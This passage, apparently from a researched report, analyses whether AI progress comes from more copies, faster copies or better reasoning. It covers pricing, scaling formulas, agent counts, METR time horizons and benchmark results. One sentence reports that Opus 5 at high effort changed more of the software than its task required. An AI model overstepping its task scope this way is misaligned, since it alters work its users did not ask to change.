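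The premium used to be much higher. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported six times the standard price for the same 2.5-fold speed-up, so the budget for 100 standard copies would have bought fewer than seven fast ones. OpenAI's premium is now similar to Anthropic's. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, and Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* lists the fast version at $100. Anthropic also halves its prices for batch processing, in which customers submit work and collect the results later. These prices include profit margins and reflect what impatient customers will pay, so they are only a rough guide to the hardware cost of speed.

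The trade-off between more copies and faster copies depends on the chip. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, 14 times the standard speed, on chips made by Cerebras. Each chip is the size of a dinner plate, which reduces the time lost moving data between chips. By Dean's figures, a Cerebras chip reads its memory 5,800 times as fast as Nvidia's H100 but holds only half as much data and costs 50 to 75 times as much. It therefore suits running a few copies very fast.

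The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new Ultrafast mode runs GPT-5.6 Sol 14 times faster* explains the speed by saying that an entire model fits on one such chip. That can't be true of the largest models, since a trillion parameters need 500 gigabytes even at half a byte each, and the chip holds only 44. OpenAI opened the service to a small group of customers and had not published a price at the time.

### When speed is worth its price

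The parallelisation penalty reduces the value of extra copies but not of extra speed. If N copies at s times the original speed make N^λ × s times as much progress, and λ = 0.5, a thousandfold increase in research effort gives about 32 times as much progress when it all comes from extra copies. It gives 100 times as much when it comes from 100 copies at ten times the speed, and 1,000 times as much when it all comes from speed.

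Waiting for experiments changes the order. The table applies Amdahl's law to the same three purchases.

| Share of original time spent waiting | 1,000 copies | 100 copies, 10 times faster | One copy, 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 32 | 92 | 91 |
| 10% | 32 | 53 | 9.9 |

If a tenth of the time is spent waiting, putting all the computing power into speed is the worst of the three choices. The table's figures favor copies, though, because they are based on all the copies running their experiments at once, and a hundred researchers need more equipment than one.

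The example also assumes that running copies ten times as fast costs no more than running ten times as many, which current prices contradict. With fast mode for Fable 5.2, the same money buys a fifth as many copies, each 2.5 times as fast. That trade is worthwhile only if 5^λ is less than 2.5, which requires λ to be below about 0.57. At the old premium for Opus 4.6, λ had to be below 0.34. Economists' estimates of λ fall on both sides of these thresholds.

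In Dean's example, a middle option uses the chips better than either extreme. With λ = 0.5, 20,000 copies at 720 tokens a second make 3.4 times as much progress as the 440,000 slowest copies, while the 1,000 fastest make 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.75, those figures fall to 1.6 and 0.3. A moderate batch on a group of closely connected chips gives up little total output for a large gain in speed, provided the connections are fast enough.

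Waiting for tools and people also limits the benefit of speed today. Alderson, a software developer who now picks models for speed once they are capable enough, estimates that a model five times as fast would only double the speed of a coding agent. He also says the price keeps everyone he knows from using the big companies' fast modes for everyday work.

### Training against inference

More training can also save computation later, since a better model may need less thinking to reach the same answer. Andy Jones (2021) measured this in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. He had programs learn by playing against themselves at Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. A program with ten times as much training could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the computation during the game. More training could no longer save computation this way once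 a program had stopped looking ahead at all.

In *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) looked for similar trade-offs elsewhere in AI. Most of the techniques they reviewed could cut training compute roughly tenfold in exchange for increasing inference compute tenfold or somewhat more. Making many attempts could save much more training compute, but only where checking an answer took little compute.

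In Ruiloba Portilla's figures on graduate-level science questions, language models with ten times the training compute needed about a fourteenth as many tokens, a result much like that for Hex. However, each token from a larger model takes more computation. If developers split extra training compute evenly between a larger model and more data, ten times the compute gives a model about three times as large. The computation needed then falls by a factor of between four and five.

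These rates suggest how to divide computing power between training and use. On the Hex figures, 1% more training cuts the computation needed in use by about 1.2%. A developer who wants to reach a given level of performance with the least total computation should keep training until training has taken about 1.2 times as much computation as all later use will. On the language-model figures, the ratio is closer to 0.65. Either way, a model that millions of people will use should get far more training than one built for a single problem. Dean estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used 40% of its computing power on training runs and 33% on serving customers, which happens to be close to the Hex ratio.

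The rule only covers levels of performance that both routes can reach, and a weaker model's score may stop rising however long it runs. Training a better model also takes months, while a company can rent more copies the same day.

A better model is also usually slower. Epoch AI compared models from the main providers and found that halving the error rate typically makes a model take two to six times as long. Cutting errors from 40% to 5% takes three halvings, so at those rates the model would take 8 to 216 times as long. The extra time probably comes partly from longer reasoning and partly from larger models, but the comparison does not separate the two.

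### More agents or more hours

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, measured a related choice, between running more agents and running them for longer. Their agents, built on Google's Gemini 3.0, competed in 30 past machine-learning contests from the website Kaggle. Each agent had its own graphics chip (GPU) for experiments, and all of them drew on a shared pool of solutions, improving or combining the better ones. The score P is the percentage of human entries that the system would have beaten. With N agents and t hours, the results fit

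P = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = α × log(γt + 1) × log(βN + 1)

The logarithms are to base 10, and the fitted values are α = 0.973, γ = 2.631 and β = 4.854. The formula predicts a score of 57 for one agent after 24 hours and 74 for eight agents, and the measured scores were 56.8 and 71.8. Adding agents or hours raises the score, but by less each time.

With C GPU-hours, the formula gives the highest score for √(γC/β) agents. For 192 GPU-hours, that means running ten agents for about 19 hours. For four times as many GPU-hours, it means running 20 agents for about 38 hours, so extra GPU-hours should increase the number of agents and their running time by the same factor.

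This advice depends heavily on the formula's shape. Agents and hours enter it in the same way, so the best number of agents would grow with the square root of the budget whatever values of α, β and γ fit the data. The experiments also used no more than eight agents. How the budget is split between agents and hours also makes little difference to the score. With 24 GPU-hours, one agent working for a day scored 56.8 and eight agents working for three hours scored 59.9. The formula predicts 61 for the best split, which is four agents working for six hours.

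Sharing results mattered more than the exact split. After 72 hours, eight agents that built on one another's solutions scored 76.0, while eight that started from scratch each time scored 65.2, only slightly more than the 63.5 of a single agent building on its own earlier work. Hambardzumyan and colleagues say the advantage of adding agents is specific to their system.

The formula is not quite a rule for trading copies against speed. Each new agent comes with a GPU, so increasing N adds experimental equipment as well as agents. The hours are also clock hours, which include the time the agents spend training and testing models.

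A better model achieved more than either. With Gemini 3.1 instead of Gemini 3.0, eight agents scored 71.7 after three hours, a score that had taken the older model 24 hours. When the formula is refitted to the newer model, the best plan for the 192 GPU-hour budget changes from ten agents for 19 hours to four agents for 48. But the predicted difference between the two plans is less than a point, so the data provide little evidence for choosing one over the other.

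### The AI 2027 assumptions

AI 2027 describes an imagined leading company that uses AI systems to do its own research. In Dean's forecast, the company runs 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second in early 2027 and 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second by the end of the year. Dean takes ten words a second as the speed of human thought, so 430 tokens a second, or about 320 words, is 32 times human speed. But his summary gives a million copies at 50 times human speed for the end of 2027, which together would produce about 2.6 times as many words.

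The forecast splits computing power roughly equally between more copies and faster copies, which Dean describes as a naive guess. He expects companies to favour speed from 2028, as additional copies become less useful and faster hardware arrives. He also assumes that the best model shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion while becoming far more capable. Better training methods would then allow more copies, faster copies and a better model at once, because a smaller model takes less time to read from memory.

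Dean's best guess is that running the AI researchers takes only 6% of the company's computing power in late 2027, while 35% goes to their experiments, 22% to producing training data and 20% to training runs. He keeps the researchers' share low because additional researchers would lack the computing power to test their ideas.

### Slow corporations

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, mainly by Ryan Greenblatt, compares three imaginary companies with the same total computing power to explore whether so many fast researchers would achieve much more than a human staff. The figures for one of the companies, AutomatedCorp, are roughly those that AI 2027 assumes once AI systems match the best human researchers.

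| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | The median at a leading AI company | The usual mix at such a company | The world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year of thinking at 50 times human speed. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's entire output in a tenth of its own year or less. He thinks the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so he expects AutomatedCorp to progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, with a best guess of about 20 times.

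Greenblatt allows for the parallelisation penalty by making the second step much larger, with 50 times as many staff instead of five. That is equivalent to a λ of 0.7 for the smaller increase and 0.3 for the larger one. At 0.3, 50 times the staff are worth only a factor of 3.2, so most of AutomatedCorp's advantage comes from speed. Together, speed and staff numbers would give a factor of about 160 if experiments were not a constraint, so an estimate of 20 already allows for a severe shortage of computing power. His figure for speed includes a factor of three for working around the clock.

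The two steps may not be symmetrical. A week is too short to start most projects, so SlowCorp may do badly for reasons that have little bearing on a company with extra time. SlowCorp also loses its best people, while AutomatedCorp brings everyone up to the level of the best, and a few outstanding researchers may matter more than many ordinary ones. Greenblatt accepts that both points have some force. He also simply assumes that the AI researchers think differently enough from one another, a large assumption for copies of one model.

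A more serious objection is that today's companies may already have about the right balance of staff and chips. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water grows much less wheat, but a hundred times as much water hardly helps, because land then limits the harvest. Greenblatt doubts that AI research is like this, since the computing power behind it grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025 without becoming useless for lack of researchers. He adds that a species 50 times slower than humans could make the same argument about its own laboratories and wrongly conclude that working at human speed would help it little.

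A reader commented on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* that experiments near the size of the largest models are the scarce resource, and that their number has not grown in the same way. Tests on small models may provide no information about the methods that matter for large ones. The reader doubted, for example, that any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2, from 2019, could have produced today's reasoning models. Greenblatt suggested that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller final model, perhaps with a thousandth of the training compute, and run many experiments close to that size. He estimated that this would sacrifice a little over four years' worth of progress in training methods, which a company moving 20 times as fast would make up in under three months.

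## How fast are the number and speed of AI systems growing?

The number of AI agents that the world's chips can run has recently grown several times faster than the speed of each agent. Better chips increase both, but more chips mostly increase the number.

### More chips and better chips

Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Epoch AI, November 2026) that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. Computing power, counted in 8-bit arithmetic operations, had grown only 2.6-fold, so each unit of it could run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier.

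Li combined data on chip sales with an index of how well each type of chip runs AI models. The usual measure of a chip is its peak rate of arithmetic, but the index, introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), also accounts for memory and the links between chips. Memory matters especially for agents, because an agent rereads the record of its work at every step. In October 2026 the average request from an agent contained 86,200 tokens and the average request from a person about 3,500, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026), which analyses traffic through a service that offers many companies' models. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis notes that long conversations strain a chip's memory and force operators to move part of the record to slower storage.

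Newer AI chips have much more memory and read it faster. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2024, holds 80 gigabytes and reads 3.35 terabytes a second. The B300, the chip in Nvidia's GB300 racks, holds 288 gigabytes and reads 8 terabytes a second. Each rack closely links 72 of these chips, while a standard H100 server links eight. By January 2026, the B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 less than a tenth, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

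The 4.6-fold figure is uncertain because chipmakers rarely disclose exact sales. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's and AMD's sales from their revenue, according to its *Methodology*. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, from May 2026, put capacity growth at 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size. That estimate assumed that chips process the whole text again for every request, which takes a lot of arithmetic. Real agents reuse most of the stored text, which saves arithmetic and makes memory the tighter limit. This may explain part of the difference between the two estimates.

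Growth in the computing power of chips sold each quarter has also slowed, from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The extra growth from better chips comes with each new generation, so it should shrink once most old chips have been replaced and return when the next generation arrives.

### From chips to a number of agents

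*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates the number of AI agents from the supply of chips. It starts with projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in AI chips, because the supply of this memory limits how many chips manufacturers can make. It converts the shipments for 2025 to 2027 into an equivalent number of GB300 chips, then multiplies that by the number of agents each chip can run at once.

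The result was about 30 to 170 million agents running the most capable models, or 1.9 billion running the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro. An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, so the more capable agents would work as many hours as roughly 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

These numbers are based on every chip running agents, with none used to train models or run experiments. If only a fifth of the chips ran agents, there would be 6 to 34 million of the more capable agents. Delays in building data centers would lower the number further. Such counts can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* gave an earlier estimate of 7 million for a single company, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

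Customers may not want so many agents. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenues would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, even if they kept growing fivefold a year. But in May, Epoch AI had expected a shortage, because demand for tokens seemed to be growing tenfold a year. A reader of Li and Bye's article objected to assuming current prices, which had been halving every quarter.

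### Falling prices

David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the price of a fixed level of AI performance fell by about 47% a quarter over three years. At that rate, the price falls 13-fold in a year. By their measure, AI has become cheaper four times as fast as DNA sequencing did and 18 times as fast as lithium batteries, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

Other estimates differ. Gundlach and colleagues, as cited by Genewein and colleagues, put the rate at five- to tenfold a year since 2023. An older analysis by Epoch AI found rates from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score a model had to reach.

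At Roodman and Emberson's rate, a budget that pays for one copy today would pay for 13 copies with the same score a year from now. They would usually be copies of a different model, because much of the fall in price comes from smaller models matching the scores of older, larger ones. A smaller model may match the old score and still do worse on unfamiliar work. Competition between sellers also lowers prices without making the models cheaper to run.

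The average price people paid per token on OpenRouter fell by 84% between early January and late November 2026, partly because customers moved to cheaper models with downloadable weights. Their total spending still rose 8.4-fold because they bought 52 times as many tokens.

### Effective compute

*Effective compute* is the amount of computing power multiplied by how efficiently programs use it. If a new method halves the computation a task needs, effective compute doubles without any new chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three yearly factors:

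1.5 (computing power per dollar) × 2.5 (investment) × 3 (efficiency of algorithms) = 11.25

They round this down to tenfold a year, or 10 billion-fold in ten years. For every copy of a model that can run today, 10 billion could run then, which is more than the number of people on Earth. The copies would have today's abilities, and the calculation assumes that all three trends continue.

The efficiency of algorithms is the least certain of the three. Genewein and colleagues mention a newer estimate of sixfold a year, which would make the ten-year total about a thousand times larger than threefold growth would. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* estimates that the training compute needed to match an already achieved level of capability falls much faster, by a factor of 60 a year. But a few very fast cases raise that average, and the median is 16. The analysis also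 leaves out commercial models whose training compute is unknown, and including them might make progress look slower.

Investment is the factor most likely to stop growing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, or close to $40 billion a year. If annual spending grew 2.5-fold each year, it would reach about $380 trillion in ten years, roughly three times what the world now produces in a year. Even if investment stopped growing, Genewein and colleagues expect the other two factors to cut the cost of running a fixed task at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost less than $1,000 in ten years.

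Computing power per dollar has grown the most steadily, for about six decades. But cheaper computation adds few agents if memory or electricity is scarce. The independent tester Artificial Analysis now rates hardware by how many agents it can run per megawatt at an acceptable speed, because electricity increasingly limits capacity. Efficiency gains could slow as developers use up the easier improvements.

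More effective compute also doesn't necessarily mean more copies. Genewein and colleagues point out that more advanced models may each need far more computation, and that developers may use much of the new capacity for research or generating training data.

### Tokens per second

The largest models still write at about the speed they did before the latest chips arrived. In spot checks in May 2026, Epoch AI found about 30 to 35 tokens a second for GPT-5.5, 40 to 45 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50 to 60 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Alderson gives the same overall range, 30 to 60, for the leading models of an earlier period. GPT-5.6 Sol's standard speed works out at about 54 tokens a second, a fourteenth of the 750 it reaches in OpenAI's Ultrafast mode.

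Chips have improved more than this suggests. A B300 reads its memory 2.4 times as fast as an H100, so a model of the same size could generate text up to 2.4 times as fast at the same batch size. Developers seem to have used much of the improvement to run larger models and more copies.

Smaller models have become faster. Alderson found companies serving GLM 5.2, an open-weight model he considers good enough for most of his daily work, at speeds from under 30 to 129 tokens a second. Specialised chips are much faster, as the Ultrafast mode shows. Alderson also mentions a public demonstration of a model that writes more than 10,000 tokens a second.

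The next generation of ordinary AI chips includes Nvidia's Vera Rubin and AMD's MI400 series. Alderson expects their faster memory alone to at least double output speed, and thinks very good models could run at over 500 tokens a second in 2027 at reasonable prices. A doubling would take a large model from 50 to 100 tokens a second, so his forecast of 500 also depends on smaller models or other improvements.

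### Comparing tokens with human words

A model that writes 50 tokens a second produces about 38 words a second. People speak at roughly 2.5 words a second and type at about 0.7. The last column of the table uses Dean's figure of ten words a second for human thought.

| Tokens per second | Words per second | Multiple of speech | Multiple of typing | Multiple of Dean's speed of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
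| 50 | 38 | 15 | 56 | 4 |
| 200 | 150 | 60 | 225 | 15 |
| 750 | 563 | 225 | 840 | 56 |

So the same model is 4, 15 or 56 times as fast as a person, depending on the comparison. None of these is a good measure of thinking speed. People do much of their thinking without words, and an architect may see at a glance that a staircase won't fit, where a model might write a page of calculations. Models also differ in how much they achieve per token. If one model needs 1,000 tokens to solve a problem and another needs 10,000, the second has to write ten times as fast to finish at the same time.

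### More tokens per task

Time per task is a better measure than output speed, and it can rise even when output speed improves. Alderson gives rough figures for one turn of a coding agent. At 50 tokens a second, the turn takes 65 seconds: 40 for the model, 15 for tools and 10 for a person to review the result. At 250 tokens a second, the model takes 8 seconds and the whole turn takes 33. But if the faster model also writes five times as many tokens, the turn takes 65 seconds again, and with ten times as many it takes 105.

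Agents are using more tokens. In December 2025, the average agent request on OpenRouter was 11 times as long as the average human one, and by October 2026 it was 24 times as long. About 99% of the tokens in agents' requests were input, which models process much faster than they write output. But an average agent conversation had 112 turns. If each turn was one request and 1% of its tokens were output, the agent wrote about 97,000 tokens per conversation. That takes 32 minutes at 50 tokens a second and about two minutes at 750. This estimate is rough because it multiplies averages from different distributions.

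Epoch AI compared error rates and running times and found that better answers usually took longer. Alderson encountered the same trade-off when he tried Anthropic's Fable, and he soon went back to the older Opus, largely because Fable was so slow.

Response times can still fall for a fixed level of performance, because models with more training often need far fewer tokens to reach the same score. A user satisfied with last year's quality may therefore get an answer sooner, even though the best available answer may take longer.

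### Numbers have grown faster

Agent capacity, the possible number of agents, grew 4.6-fold in a year. The speed at which a leading chip reads its memory rose 2.4-fold over about two years, or roughly 1.5-fold a year, so the ratio of agent capacity to the possible speed of each agent about tripled in a year. Large models did not use all of that possible speed. If their output rates stayed level, as the figures from Alderson and Epoch AI suggest, the ratio of agent capacity to actual speed rose 4.6-fold.

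The gap is probably wider for agents of a fixed ability. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, 4.6 times the capacity can run about 14 times as many agents as good as last year's. Alderson's figures suggest that models he considers good enough for his work now run perhaps two or three times as fast as the leading models he used before.

Specialised chips could narrow the gap. OpenAI's Ultrafast mode offers a 14-fold increase in speed in one step, while agent capacity takes about 21 months to grow that much at the current rate.

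## How much of recent AI progress is better reasoning?

The best AI models solve problems that no model could solve a year ago, but they also write far more before they answer. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this extra writing, which counts as a gain in speed, accounts for most of the recent improvement.

### Ord's argument

Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025) compares Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reasons at length, with the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Ord assumed it was built on. He plotted the newer model's score against the number of tokens it wrote, then measured how far the older model fell below that line. That gap is the gain from training when both models write the same amount, and the rest of the gain came from writing more tokens.

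| Benchmark | Points gained with the same number of tokens | Points gained from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH level 5) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Harder competition mathematics (OTIS Mock AIME) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the longest reasoning took 30 times as many tokens and so cost 30 times as much. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but it pays for long reasoning every time a model uses it.

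However, the split counts gains that also needed training as gains from longer reasoning. Ord himself writes that reinforcement learning taught the model to make productive use of the longer reasoning. His data don't include a run in which the older model wrote 30 times as much. If it had gained nothing from doing so, all 34 points on MATH would be a difference in quality, but if it had gained 28 points, those would be a difference in the amount of computation.

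Epoch AI, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), agreed that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer reasoning, but expected the cost to fall quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens at high effort to solve 27% of FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million at low effort for the same score, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months.

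Lower prices alone would not be enough to answer Ord, because prices can fall without any improvement in reasoning. The fall in tokens used is better evidence, since it means the newer model got further with each token.

Epoch AI also questioned a second estimate, from *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025). Ord estimated from OpenAI's charts for its o1 model that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. But OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, and better training methods can make the learning curve much steeper.

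*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) adjusted for prices across many models released up to November 2025. With the cost of running the test held fixed, scores on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast as they did without that adjustment. Spending explained much less of the progress on OTIS Mock AIME, where Ord had attributed 92% of the gain to longer reasoning. The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Ord counted the tokens used in a single step, from a model that answers directly to one that reasons at length. Gundlach and colleagues measured spending in dollars over a longer period, so lower token prices offset some of the cost of longer reasoning.

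### Larger tasks cost more

Costs also rise when models take on larger tasks. An agent that spends $1 on a task that takes a person one hour and $8 on one that takes eight hours is equally efficient on both. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* therefore divides the cost of a task by the time a person needs for it, using data from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

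At their cheapest, the agents cost between $0.40 and $40 per hour of human work, compared with $120 for a software engineer. Near the limit of their abilities they cost far more, up to $350 an hour for OpenAI's o3. Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising along with the length of the tasks.

His method probably overstates the cost near that limit. It divides the budget per task at which an agent stops improving by the length of task the agent solves half the time, but that budget has to cover the longest tasks the agent can solve. Suppose an agent solves two-hour tasks half the time and typically spends $5 on each, but needs a budget of $100 because of a few eight-hour tasks. The method gives $50 an hour, while the typical two-hour task costs $2.50 an hour. In addition, METR had only estimated the prices of OpenAI's models.

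### Older models with larger budgets

A more direct test is to give an older model as much computation as it can use and see whether it matches a newer one given a modest amount. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 includes results that allow this comparison with the previous model, Opus 4.8.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 on a modest budget |
|---|---|---|
| Science and engineering tasks (FrontierBench) | 18.7 | 25, at low effort |
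| Changes to open-source software (FrontierCode, main set) | 46.5, at its best setting | 53.4, at medium effort |
| FrontierCode, extended set | 59.6, at its best setting | 63.6, at medium effort |
| Rebuilding programs (ProgramBench) | 90, after five sessions | 83, after one session |

On FrontierCode, Opus 4.8 scored lower at all five effort settings than Opus 5 did at medium effort. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol peaked at 47.5 on the main set, while Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June, reached 53.5. On FrontierBench, Opus 5 at low effort beat Opus 4.8 while using 64% fewer tokens than Opus 5 needed for its best score of 44.4. These results point to better reasoning, although Anthropic did not test whether Opus 4.8 could catch up by making hundreds of attempts with a verifier.

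ProgramBench gave the opposite result. Each session let the model continue from its earlier code with up to a million new tokens. Opus 4.8 improved from 80% to 90% over five sessions, overtaking Opus 5's first attempt. Up to that level, the two models differ only in how many tokens they need. Opus 5 reached 93% after five sessions.

More effort can also lower a score. At effort settings above "high", Opus 5 did worse on FrontierCode because it changed more of the software than the task required. A short instruction to stay within the task mostly fixed this, so the decline did not reflect a limit on its reasoning.

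Tools can raise a score more than a new generation of models does. On Chartography, a test of reading specialised charts, Opus 4.8 scored 75% when it could crop and analyse the images with software. Opus 5 scored 83% with the same tools but 29.6% without them. Anyone who compared an old model without tools to a new one with them would credit better reasoning for a gain that came mostly from the tools.

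The METR data that Ord used extend the comparison to longer tasks. As the token budget grew, each model's performance levelled off, so an older model could not catch up by using more tokens. With few tokens, however, o1 did better than the newer o3 and GPT-5.

### Answers without written reasoning

Researchers can also remove the effect of longer reasoning by making models answer immediately. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.5 under this restriction. GPT-6 Astra did at least as well on 33 of 37 benchmarks, and its average score was 19.5 points higher. Accuracy rose from 1% to 55% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, from 64% to 89% on GPQA Diamond, and from 39% to 77% on competition mathematics.

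Neither model could get these answers by reasoning for longer or running more copies, so this is some of the clearest evidence of better reasoning. But GPT-6 Astra may do more computation for each token. Extra computation helps it, since adding 500 meaningless counting numbers to each competition problem raised its score by another 12 points. It also remained poor at some puzzles, solving 31% of Sudokus, compared with 25% for GPT-5.5.

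### METR's time horizons

METR defines an AI agent's *time horizon* as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the agent completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the series in November 2026 with much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

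Running extra copies of a model explains little of this growth, because METR counts only work that people cannot easily divide. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems, for example, count as one-hour tasks rather than one long task. Extra tokens alone do not explain the growth either, because METR tries to run each agent until its performance levels off.

The growth could still come from one narrow kind of improvement. In an essay summarised in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord shows that a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human would explain why agents fail more often at longer tasks. On that model, halving the risk doubles the horizon. Extending GPT-5's horizon to a 40-hour week would require a risk about 17 times lower. An agent could achieve that by making fewer mistakes or correcting more of them, without having better ideas.

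A time horizon ten times as long also does not mean that reasoning is ten times better. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the times humans take on the tasks changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

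### The Epoch Capabilities Index and pretraining loss

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score by estimating how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A model can earn a higher ECI score by reasoning better or by writing more, so the index cannot show why scores rose.

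*Pretraining loss* measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before any reinforcement learning. Lower loss means better prediction. The measure leaves out written reasoning altogether. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed loss as a common measure of progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

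Ord wrote in 2025 that pretraining growth had stalled, and later that he expected companies to return to it. The new figures suggest that they did, but do not show that progress will stay this fast. *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that OpenAI fixed long-standing problems with its largest training runs, so two years of delayed improvements arrived together.

Loss also does not measure all of a model's quality. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) stresses that loss does not capture reinforcement learning.

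The ECI shows no sudden acceleration like the one in OpenAI's loss. METR researchers suggest this may be because models differ in how well they use extra tokens, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits the difficulty with Ord's split, which is that the benefit of longer reasoning depends on the model doing it.

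### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out unfamiliar interactive games without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the leading models scored under 1%. By July, Anthropic's system card listed 1.5% for Opus 4.8, 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, as Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

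GPT-6.2 Astra's last 30 points came from a change in the setup, since the model was the same. The rise on the standard setup is stronger evidence that models have improved. But it does not show how much of the improvement comes from a general ability to learn new rules, because developers have had eight months to train models on similar games. The scores are also not controlled for the amount of reasoning.

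### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes how prime numbers are distributed. According to the hypothesis, all the function's important zeros lie on a single line, which limits how far the number of primes can stray from a simple estimate. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions.

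Alpöge guided the approach at first, but he says in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Five days after the first release, a 76,000-line version appeared, which Michael Rubinstein confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

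The certificate shows that the proof is correct, but not how many agents or how much computation Claude needed. The length of the proof is a poor guide to either. At ten tokens a line and 50 tokens a second, one copy of Claude would take 39 days to write out the long version and about four hours to write out the short one. Neither figure includes the time spent finding the argument.

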